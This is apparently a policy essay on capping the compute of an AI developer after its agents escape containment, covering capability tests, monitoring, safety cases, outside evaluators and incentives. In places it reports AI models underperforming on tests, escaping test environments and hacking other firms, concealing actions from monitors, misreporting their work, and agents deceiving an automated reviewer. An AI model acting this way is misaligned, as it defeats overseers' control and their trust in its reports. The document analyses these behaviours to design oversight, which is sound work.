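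The best response to deliberate underperformance is for the regulator or its contractors to run the tests themselves, with enough access to fine-tune the model, give it good tools and try hard to raise its score. The law could also make it an offence to conceal a capability. These measures would make underperformance riskier, but testing cannot prove that a model could not have done better.

Testing also comes late, because nobody can test a finished model until the developer has trained it, and by then any dangerous model already exists. A regulator can order D to delete the model, but anyone with access to its files can copy them. The largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and Barnett argues that it could be impossible to verify that every copy is gone. By contrast, a bank that went over its asset cap could sell loans until it was back under the cap.

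A regulator could reduce this problem by testing partly trained models and by forecasting from smaller ones. If capability rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, the developer could train a few small models with the same methods and extrapolate to the larger one. The forecast would still have a wide margin of error. In the LLaMA families, a tenfold increase in compute added between about 0.28 and 0.46 units of capability, and the gap between those figures equals about four months of progress at the frontier. The developer could then improve the finished model through post-training.

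### Using several measures together

A regulator could limit compute to stop D before a dangerous run, and use capability tests to catch what that limit missed. The main limit would be a ceiling on the compute used in each run, counted by Aguirre's rules and lowered on a schedule. A separate limit on research compute would stop D from using its freed capacity for thousands of experiments. The regulator could check both figures against records of chips and rentals, and could lower the next year's ceiling if tests showed that a model was more capable than expected.

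A low score should not earn D any extra compute. Otherwise D could get a larger run by making its current model look weak. Under this rule, D would still have some reason to underperform, to avoid a cut, but at most it could keep the ceiling already in the schedule. This arrangement also fits the view that regulators should combine compute thresholds with capability tests and monitoring after release, which *Beyond Training* attributes even to writers sympathetic to the thresholds.

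The combination would be harder to work under than the asset cap. Wells Fargo's managers had one number to watch and could decide for themselves how to stay below it. D's managers would have several, some of which would change every year or after a test, and they could challenge the regulator's method at each change.

How well the combination worked would depend heavily on how long the order lasted. If one side believes efficiency triples each year and the other believes it improves sixfold, their estimates of what D's run is worth would differ by a factor of 2 after one year and 8 after three. After seven years, roughly as long as the Wells Fargo cap lasted, they would differ by a factor of 128. A regulator could therefore rely mainly on compute in a short order but would have to rely increasingly on the tests in a long one.

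## What an AI developer would have to repair, and who would judge it

Suppose that AI agents at Developer D, the hypothetical company, have broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools.) A regulator has capped the compute D can use for training runs and must decide what D has to do before lifting the cap. It could demand better governance, better controls, or evidence that the models themselves are safe. The Wells Fargo order covered governance and controls, but it did not require the bank to prove that no employee would ever want to open a sham account again.

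### Governance and controls

Governance at an AI developer determines who can stop a training run, whether the board hears of an escape and whether a manager loses pay for ignoring one. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI proposed rules on these matters for reinforcement learning. Before each run, the team would give several senior managers, such as a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, a written argument that the run was safe. Any of them could veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The managers in charge of a run would also be held accountable for any incident when their performance was reviewed.

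These rules resemble the Wells Fargo order's demands on accountability and pay, but everyone with a veto would work for OpenAI. An outside reviewer could check such a system much as they would check a bank's, by reading minutes, interviewing staff and finding out whether anyone had ever used the veto.

Controls are the barriers around a model. Containment limits what it can reach, monitoring checks for bad behaviour, and security protects the surrounding systems. A reviewer can test all three by attacking them. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now tests its controls this way continuously and trains frontier models without live internet access.

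OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the July attack through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A replay is a weak test, because the engineers knew what they were looking for. Nobody had planned the September escape, so it was a better test. Containment failed again, but the monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

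### Why evidence about the models is harder to get

Good controls limit what a model can do if it misbehaves. Alignment concerns whether it would misbehave at all, and developers mostly study it by testing how a model behaves in many situations.

Even a perfect score leaves room for rare failures. If a model fails independently with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a rough upper limit on p:

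p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

After 1,000 trials without an escape, a reviewer could therefore be 95% confident only that the model escapes in less than about 0.3% of such trials. At a rate of 0.3%, there would be about 420 escapes in 141,000 runs, the number Anthropic searched after the summer's incidents.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is doubtful. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, adds that results vary more when testers move from a single model to systems of several agents. D's escape involved agents, so the reviewer would have to rely on these less consistent results.

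OpenAI met this problem with a model built to work for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that existing tests had not captured, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company paused access, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and then restored limited access. A model can also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's September proposal therefore included tracking how often models recognise tests and setting limits beyond which a run could not continue, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

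Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can search this chain of thought for a plan to cheat that might not be visible in the model's actions. This works only if the text reflects what the model is really doing. If training penalizes any mention of cheating in the chain of thought, the model may learn to stop cheating, or it may learn only to stop mentioning it.

OpenAI found that it had accidentally exposed some models' reasoning to reward systems in this way. It saw no clear loss in its ability to monitor those models, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough pressure of this kind would damage that ability. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

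That is fairly good news about those training runs, but it may not last. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. That is why the first of OpenAI's proposed industry-wide limits would depend on monitoring, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

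A regulator could therefore ask D to show that its controls would hold even if a model tried to defeat them, an approach researchers call AI control. It should not make D prove that its models are harmless, because nobody yet knows how to prove that. OpenAI says that during research it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, and depends heavily on security and containment instead.

### Safety cases

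D would set out this evidence in a safety case. Anthropic has adopted the UK AI Security Institute's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly describes arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. Under a compute ceiling, D would need to make its case earlier, by arguing that it could safely train the next model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, which covers both decisions.

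A safety case breaks one large claim into smaller ones that people can check. Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, is examining four such claims at OpenAI:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

A reviewer should probably first check whether the monitors would detect a model's plans. If they would not, the lack of any recorded attempt is weak evidence that none took place.

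The argument can also fail where the smaller claims meet. Suppose D shows that a model escapes containment in 1% of attempts and that its monitors miss 1% of escapes. The chance of an undetected escape is

P(escape) × P(missed, given an escape).

If the monitors' 1% miss rate applies to real escapes, the chance of an undetected escape is 1 in 10,000. But a model able to escape may also be able to tamper with the logs. If the monitors miss half of successful escapes, the chance is 1 in 200, which is 50 times as high. METR and Redwood found a weakness at OpenAI that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. A reviewer should therefore test the controls together.

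OpenAI's proposal would help with this, because it includes storing unalterable records of agents' actions and pausing a run automatically if nobody responds to a serious alert. But it covers only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", admitting that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. Its Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but none of this requires an outsider's approval.

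### A release condition for Developer D

The following condition adapts the Wells Fargo order to D's escape.

1. Within 30 days, D submits a plan. It explains what D thinks caused the escape, what D will change, who is responsible for each change and who may stop a training run.
2. The regulator accepts or rejects the plan within 30 days, gives written reasons and publishes the outcome.
3. D carries out the plan within 90 days. It reports any further escape within 72 hours.
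4. Outside reviewers appointed by the regulator take up to 45 days to interview staff, attack the controls with D's strongest model and check the safety case for D's next, larger run.
5. The regulator decides within another 30 days whether D has met the conditions. If so, the ceiling ends, but the rest of the order stays in force.
6. Six months later, reviewers check whether the controls have held in ordinary use, including during any larger run. If they have not, the ceiling returns.

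If no plans were rejected, the ceiling would last 225 days, or about seven and a half months. That is close to the eight months in the original Wells Fargo timetable, which the bank missed by years. If the regulator missed its deadline, the ceiling would stay and D could ask a court to order a decision. Lifting the ceiling automatically would be simpler, but an understaffed regulator might then let a dangerous run go ahead by accident.

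The largest change from the bank's order is that reviewers would have to try to defeat D's controls before the ceiling ends. Wells Fargo could grow again before the review of whether its repairs had worked. If they had been weak, the bank might have mistreated more customers, but it could have compensated them later. D's next model could break out during training. A second review, after the ceiling ends, would concentrate on whether the controls survive ordinary pressures, such as a rushed deadline or the departure of the engineer who built them.

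### When nobody knows the cause

Suppose D has rebuilt its test environment and its monitors catch every simulated escape, but its researchers cannot explain why the agents tried to get out. D could argue that the cause no longer matters because the controls would stop another attempt.

Zvi Mowshowitz rejects that argument in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. He accepts monitoring as an extra layer of defence, but not as a lasting answer to models that keep trying to escape and getting better at it. He writes that a developer that repeatedly patches the latest incident is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI's experience gives him some support, since the September escape came after weeks of repairs and used a different weakness from the July one.

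The regulator could require D to test its explanation. If D blames training tasks that rewarded cheating, D could train two copies of a small model, one with those tasks and one without, and count how often each tries to escape. Similar counts would suggest that the explanation is wrong. A clear difference would support it, although a small model may not behave like a large one.

If no explanation survives, the regulator could raise the ceiling in steps instead of keeping or ending it. It could double the permitted compute, have the reviewers attack the controls again with the resulting model, and double the compute again if the controls hold. D would grow more slowly because it did not understand its own models, which seems fair. But each test shows only that the controls can contain the model D has just trained. The next model will be stronger, so the steps should be small.

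### When the reviewer depends on the developer

Wells Fargo hired its own reviewers, but the San Francisco Fed had to approve them. No comparable authority approves the outside evaluators that AI developers now use.

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Anthropic has gone further towards keeping the promise. On 15 October it announced that six people from METR had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic cannot veto the findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR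 may question in public.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo has a team of six inside the company for four months. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to check the quality of the company's alignment tests, and it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

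Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but says they have far less access than an employee. They cannot read OpenAI's internal messages, and the company limits whom they may speak to. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That question was central to the Wells Fargo order, so even four good reports would not address the governance part of D's release condition.

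Financial ties are the more familiar threat to a reviewer's independence. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic bars evaluators from owning its shares or depending on it financially or operationally. Yet the first evaluator it named was Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

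A regulator could solve most of the payment problem by charging D a fee and hiring reviewers itself. It could also bar the reviewers from other work for D for some years before and after the review.

Access is harder to deal with, because even an evaluator that takes no money needs the developer's cooperation. A reviewer who expects to return next year may word a finding gently. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more open.

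Employees matter as much as documents. *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (CNBC, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

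D's order should therefore create a legal right of access, protect staff who speak to the reviewers, and let the reviewers publish a list of whatever D refused to show them. Not every state's law provides for this yet. California's frontier AI act, as passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to commission an audit.

Strict independence rules would shrink an already small pool of qualified reviewers. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic withholds its models' design partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. A regulator that excluded everyone with ties to a developer might be left with reviewers who did not understand the systems. It would probably do better to accept some experts with ties, publish those ties, and pair each of these experts with a reviewer who had none.

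### When something new goes wrong before the ceiling ends

Suppose that in the last week of the review, one of D's agents deceives a user about what it has done. D has repaired everything in its plan, which does not mention deception. Wells Fargo was in a similar position when the OCC faulted its money-laundering controls in September 2024, and the Federal Reserve still lifted the cap.

D's order should say in advance how much a new failure counts. If the same control fails again, D has not finished the repair and the outside review should start over. An attempt that the controls stop should count as evidence that they work. A new kind of failure, such as the deception, should go to the reviewers, who could have 30 days to judge whether it undermines the safety case.

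OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows why an automatic penalty would be a mistake. In internal tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the company's head of safety systems described both problems to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI found the problems and acted on them. A regulator that restarted the clock after every such discovery would give D a reason to test less.

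It would also give D a reason to conceal failures. OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after others reported them, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). For example, its officials knew that agents had taken over a dormant German wiki but did not disclose it, and later said it was not a security incident. D's order should penalize concealing a failure much more heavily than the failure itself. A failure reported within 72 hours might delay the decision by at most 30 days, while a concealed one would make D start over.

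### Whether safety research needs an exemption

A compute ceiling could hinder the repair, because under Aguirre's way of counting D might have no allowance left to retrain its largest model. The amount of compute the repair needs therefore matters.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives some idea of what repair could involve. In the study, AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and cheating on tasks, in small open models. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, had its code approved, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent the result to a separate evaluator.

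On all ten problems, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven problems for which experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the best automated method beat the best human one after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favors the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning automated method was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

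The agents proposed 1,601 methods. If each had used 30 minutes on a chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the training would have taken

1,601 × 1,800 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

That is about 1/430,000 of D's ceiling of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a single run. The figure excludes the compute that the agents and tests used, but a ceiling on large training runs would hardly affect this sort of research on small models.

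In another experiment, Chen and colleagues used a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best needed only about 2,400 training examples and brought the model to 65% on an automated audit, while the version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72%. Under a strict count, D could not do even this much to repair its own largest model. The order should therefore let D use a little extra compute to correct a finished model, perhaps 1% of what it took to train.

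These results do not justify a much larger exemption. The agents could improve only what they could measure, and Chen and colleagues note that no test exists for new or rare failures. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so studying them could take far more compute than half an hour on one chip. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) also warns of errors that neither people nor agents notice, which would leave a developer wrongly confident that it had aligned its next model. D's unexplained escape might well be one of these harder problems.

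An exemption would also be easy to abuse. Training a model to make fewer false claims is safety research that also makes a better product. If someone changed the tests, the same team of agents could work on raising coding scores instead. In the study, a method failed the capability check only if it made the model significantly worse at general tasks. A regulator would also need a check that rejected exempt work if it made the model significantly better at dangerous tasks.

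D could gain from an exemption for safety work without mislabelling anything. Suppose the limit allows D 100 units of research compute, and D already uses 10 of them for safety. If the regulator exempts all safety work, those 10 units no longer count toward the limit, and D can use 100 units for other research instead of 90, an increase of 11%. Exempting only safety compute above the original 10 units would remove this gain.

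Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer, for instance by disguising a plan that the rules forbade. The researchers had given the reviewer the code as well as the description, and they required a new approval for any later change to the code. A regulator could apply the same rules to D, whose human researchers would have stronger motives than the agents to misrepresent a project.

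OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 suggests a more modest alternative. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, while much of OpenAI's work was paused, the company moved safety and alignment projects to its newly secured systems first. The safety work got priority but still had to meet the new security standard. D's order could likewise reserve part of its ordinary research allowance for safety, so that D would gain nothing by labeling other research as safety work. Together with the small allowance for correcting finished models, that would probably be enough.

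### Why the bank's timetable does not fit

The Wells Fargo cap lasted 88 months. In 2026 several groups estimated that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling about every four months. The UK AI Security Institute put the figure at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and Anthropic put it at roughly four in *When AI builds itself*. At that rate, task length grows over m months by a factor of

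2^(m ÷ 4).

Eight months, the shortest time the 2018 order allowed for, would be long enough for two doublings, or a fourfold increase. Eighty-eight months would be long enough for 22, or an increase by a factor of about 4.2 million. The table shows how many of the 22 doublings would fall in each stage of the bank's repair.

| Stage at Wells Fargo | Months | Doublings at four months each |
|---|---|---|
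| From the order to an acceptable plan | 36 | 9 |
| From the plan to the outside review | 43 | 10.75 |
| From the review to the end of the cap | 9 | 2.25 |

The figure of 4.2 million is not a forecast, since a one-hour task multiplied by it would take about 2,100 years of full-time work, which no test could measure. The figure also depends heavily on the doubling time. If task length doubled every seven months, as METR estimated for 2019 to 2025, it would double between 12 and 13 times in 88 months, and the one-hour task would become about three years of work. The trend also describes the industry's best models, and D would improve more slowly under its ceiling. Finally, a doubling of task length does not mean a doubling of danger.

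The comparison also cannot show how long D's repair would take. D might finish its technical repairs in weeks, as OpenAI did after its September escape, and still need a year to change how its managers behave.

The comparison does show that evidence from a review of an AI developer would go out of date quickly. The Federal Reserve took nine months to act on the bank's review, about as long as the order had first allowed for the whole repair. That delay was tolerable because the bank's business barely changed in the meantime. If the length of tasks that the leading AI models can handle doubled every four months, it would grow nearly fivefold in the nine months after the reviewers finished. An attack test using the older models would then provide little evidence about whether the controls could hold the new ones.

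Evidence about governance stays valid for longer, because a safety chief who can stop a training run is as useful with next year's model as with this year's. The regulator could therefore give D a year or more to show that its management had changed, as long as reviewers repeated the attacks on D's controls whenever it had a substantially stronger model, and at least once in the four months before the ceiling ended.

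## What capping one developer does to its incentives and its rivals

The threat of a growth cap could make an AI developer more careful before anything goes wrong. But imposing one would push customers, staff and chips towards other developers, and premise 7 fails if this makes those developers more dangerous.

### The deterrence calculation

A sanction deters a firm from breaking a rule when

p × C > G,

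where p is the chance that the firm suffers the sanction, C is what the sanction would cost it, and G is what it gains by breaking the rule.

Take a developer whose revenue is running at $60 billion a year and would double over the next twelve months. Anthropic is roughly this large. It took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), which is a yearly rate of about $67 billion. With steady growth, the developer's revenue for the year would be

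60 ÷ ln 2 ≈ $86.6 billion.

If the developer's revenue stayed frozen at the starting rate, it would take in $60 billion, $26.6 billion less than it would without the freeze. A fine of 3% of that revenue, the highest percentage in Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, would cost it $1.8 billion, about a fifteenth as much. Wells Fargo expected its own cap to cost at most $400 million in the first year. The same kind of order would cost a developer far more because it would give up more growth.

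The $26.6 billion is an upper bound on the lost growth, since revenue could still grow under a compute ceiling. The developer could find new customers for its existing models and sell more to current customers. The Tribune's *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning Anthropic's existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. But some of that increase must have come from better models, and a ceiling would slow the development of such models.

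Lost revenue also overstates lost profit, because serving customers costs money. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At that margin, $26.6 billion of revenue yields $2.9 billion of profit. But a developer that has already promised to pay for its chips saves little by leaving them idle, so its loss would probably be between $2.9 billion and $26.6 billion. The table shows the minimum probability of each sanction needed to deter a developer from a shortcut worth $1 billion.

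| Sanction | Cost | Chance needed to deter a $1 billion gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of 3% of revenue | $1.8 billion | 56% |
| One-year freeze, counting profit at an 11% margin | $2.9 billion | 34% |
| One-year freeze, counting all lost revenue | $26.6 billion | 4% |

The gain from a shortcut can also be large. If skipping a safety review brought all of the developer's growth forward by one month, it would add about $5 billion to the year's revenue. Even the full freeze would then deter the developer only if the developer thought the chance of a cap was above 19%.

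The length of the cap matters as much as its likelihood. A freeze of T years costs the developer, in billions of dollars of revenue,

60 × [(2ᵀ − 1) ÷ ln 2 − T].

That comes to about $0.3 billion for six weeks, $5.9 billion for six months and $140 billion for two years. A freeze of less than about three and a half months would cost less than the fine. An open-ended cap like Wells Fargo's is a stronger threat because the developer cannot assume it will end soon.

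Investors do not seem to have feared a short delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the company's six-week delay, Ortutay reports. But the rise may have had other causes. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy them.

No regulator has yet capped an AI developer's growth, so managers may think the risk is close to zero. The first cap would raise that estimate at every developer, and it might make rivals more careful even though it would not apply to them.

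### Concealment

A developer that fears a cap has more reason to hide whatever might trigger one. Reporting an incident is the cheaper choice only if

cost after reporting < chance of discovery × cost after concealment.

The timetable suggested earlier for Developer D would keep it under a ceiling for about seven and a half months, which could cost it up to $9 billion in revenue. If D believed that only one in five hidden incidents came to light, the penalty for hiding one would have to exceed $45 billion to make disclosure the less expensive choice. On the same assumptions, a freeze would have to last about 15 months to cost D that much.

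The public sometimes learns of incidents late even without the threat of a cap. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal and Politico reported that OpenAI's agents had hacked RubyGems, an online coding service, months before they attacked Hugging Face, according to Alaska Native News' *‘Hit the Brakes’*. A victim outside the company can report an attack, but if an agent escapes its test environment without leaving the developer's network, perhaps only the developer will know.

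Mandatory reports would not solve this. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could write reporting rules that a determined developer couldn't easily game. He says that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another for its own use. Embedded evaluators might also miss a hidden incident because their access is limited.

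The best remedy is to change what triggers the cap. D could be capped for concealing an incident or failing to fix its causes, but if it reported the incident promptly, it would only be given a deadline for fixing them. D would then lose little by reporting, and even a modest chance of discovery would be enough to deter concealment. The Wells Fargo cap worked somewhat like this, since the Federal Reserve imposed it after years of asking the bank to fix known weaknesses. The disadvantage is that D would have less to fear from its first careless accident, even though that accident could be disastrous.

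### A developer the state cannot do without

A regulator may not dare to cap a company that the government or the economy depends on. Anthropic has about $450 billion of cloud agreements that last seven to ten years and that it cannot cancel, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Understanding AI estimates that the company's yearly revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for the computing it has promised to buy. If a cap prevented that growth, cloud companies, chip makers and their lenders would also lose money, and all of them would lobby against the cap.

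The government also has its own uses for the models. OpenAI argues in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI already strengthens national security, including defence against cyberattacks. Officials who rely on a developer for that defence will hesitate to hold back its next model.

A growth cap is easier to impose on such a company than a shutdown, because its existing services keep running, as Wells Fargo's did. American officials also showed in 2026 that they would restrict a leading developer. They forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Fortune (2026) reported that they made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. But these restrictions covered only model releases, and Anthropic's lasted less than three weeks. Keeping a developer from growing for a year would take more resolve.

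The regulator could exempt work that the government urgently needed, as the Federal Reserve exempted pandemic loans. The exemption would have to be narrow, because if it covered any training run with a military use, D could train the model that worried the regulator by presenting it as a defence project.

### Money for the repair

A cap could drive investors away and leave a developer too little money to fix its problems, though probably not quickly at the richest companies. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), and its share sale in November raised another $81 billion. Wells Fargo's extra spending on controls was about $2.5 billion a year, less than 2% of what Anthropic held in June.

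A long cap could still leave a developer short of money. Commitments of $450 billion, spread evenly over seven to ten years, come to $45 billion to $64 billion a year. If the developer's annual revenue were frozen at $60 billion, the payments would take between three quarters of it and slightly more than all of it. Managers looking for savings might then cut safety staff, who bring in no sales. The order could prevent this by setting a minimum budget for the repair and forbidding share buybacks until the work was done. A smaller developer might run out of money and have to close.

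### Models already in use

A cap on new training does not restrict a dangerous model that the public is already using. In September 2026, Senator Chris Van Hollen said that OpenAI should immediately withdraw GPT-6 Astra from public use if it could not guarantee the model's safety and monitor it effectively (The Tribune, *It doesn't go nearly far enough*, 2026). If he was right about the danger, the regulator would have needed the power to restrict or recall models. It could withdraw the current model and also cap training of the next one.

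The developer can also use an existing model internally to help build a better one. Amodei has suggested that all developers might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model this way, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The regulator could extend that wait for a capped developer until the repair was complete.

### Where customers, staff and chips would go

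When Wells Fargo turned deposits away, some went to smaller banks more vulnerable to a run. A capped AI developer would probably lose customers faster than the bank did. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and the company has warned that many large clients have no long-term contract, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. In its prospectus, the company also said customers might switch to cheaper or open-source models.

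Customers may already have begun to switch. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 147% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by only 45% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to users' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions claims that demand is seasonally weak in the third quarter, so the slowdown is only weak evidence that customers are switching.

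The customers would not have to accept a much worse model. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He had reason to stress how close the race was, since he was arguing that a six-week delay was a real sacrifice. But if he is roughly right, capping the leading developer would delay the next advance by only a few months, until a rival made it. Capping a developer in third place would not delay it, though it would still stop one careless company from training a stronger model.

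Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what a cap can achieve. Many of the strongest come from Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek, so open-weight models probably trail the American leaders by about as much as Chinese models do. A customer who doesn't need the best model could switch to one of them, and no American regulator could supervise how the customer used it.

Rivals would find it harder to absorb D's computing. Asianet Newsable reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have been unwilling to sell Anthropic all the capacity it wants, partly because they increasingly see it as a competitor. New data centres need a lot of electricity, water and land, and Mint's *Trump’s AI game plan* describes a growing backlash against them. A rival that won D's customers would need chips to serve them, and might have to divert some from its own training while chips were scarce.

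This works only if D keeps its chips. If the regulator capped D's total computing capacity, suppliers would have spare chips to sell to someone else, and some could use the chips themselves. Anthropic, for example, expects to spend up to $114.5 billion with Google through 2033 and up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI and Nvidia, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Google and SpaceXAI both train models that compete with Anthropic's. A cap on training runs that left D free to serve customers would therefore move less computing to rivals than a cap on total capacity would.

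Researchers can move more easily than data centres. Those who wanted to work on the largest models would have a reason to leave D, and they would take their knowledge of its methods with them. Some researchers also care about how a company behaves, and a cap could send them to more careful companies by publicly marking D as unsafe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that competitors became more interested in those practices when the recruits told them this was the reason.

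### When displacement lowers the danger

Let f be the share of D's blocked work that moves to rivals, and r the danger of that work at the rivals relative to its danger at D. The cap lowers total danger if

f × r < 1.

If 80% of the work moves to rivals that are just as dangerous as D, the cap reduces total danger by a fifth of what the blocked work would have added. If those rivals are 1.5 times as dangerous, f × r is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and the cap increases total danger by the same amount.

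The regulator can act only on failures it knows about, so capping D for its failures doesn't guarantee that r is below 1. A developer that lets evaluators in and reports its incidents may look worse than one that does neither, and a careless regulator could move customers from the more honest company to the less honest one. The regulator should therefore inspect D's closest rivals before, or at least when, it imposes a cap.

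The formula adds up danger across developers. That suits misuse and small accidents, where more activity brings more harm. It suits catastrophe less well, because a single sufficiently powerful and badly controlled model could cause one, whoever trained it. The risk then depends mainly on when the first model that powerful appears and how careful its developer is. Capping D would help most if D were well ahead and unusually careless. It would do harm if D were the most careful of several companies close to building such a powerful model.

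### One developer or the whole industry

A limit on every developer would leave nobody in the country free to take over the work. In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government, in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. At its launch, 1,134 people had signed it, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories did not call for a stop or a pause.

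Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the developers' position in its title. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. A cap on one developer forces it to hold back while the others press on, the outcome every developer most wants to avoid. Developers would therefore fear a cap as a punishment, but capping one of them is an inefficient way to slow the whole field.

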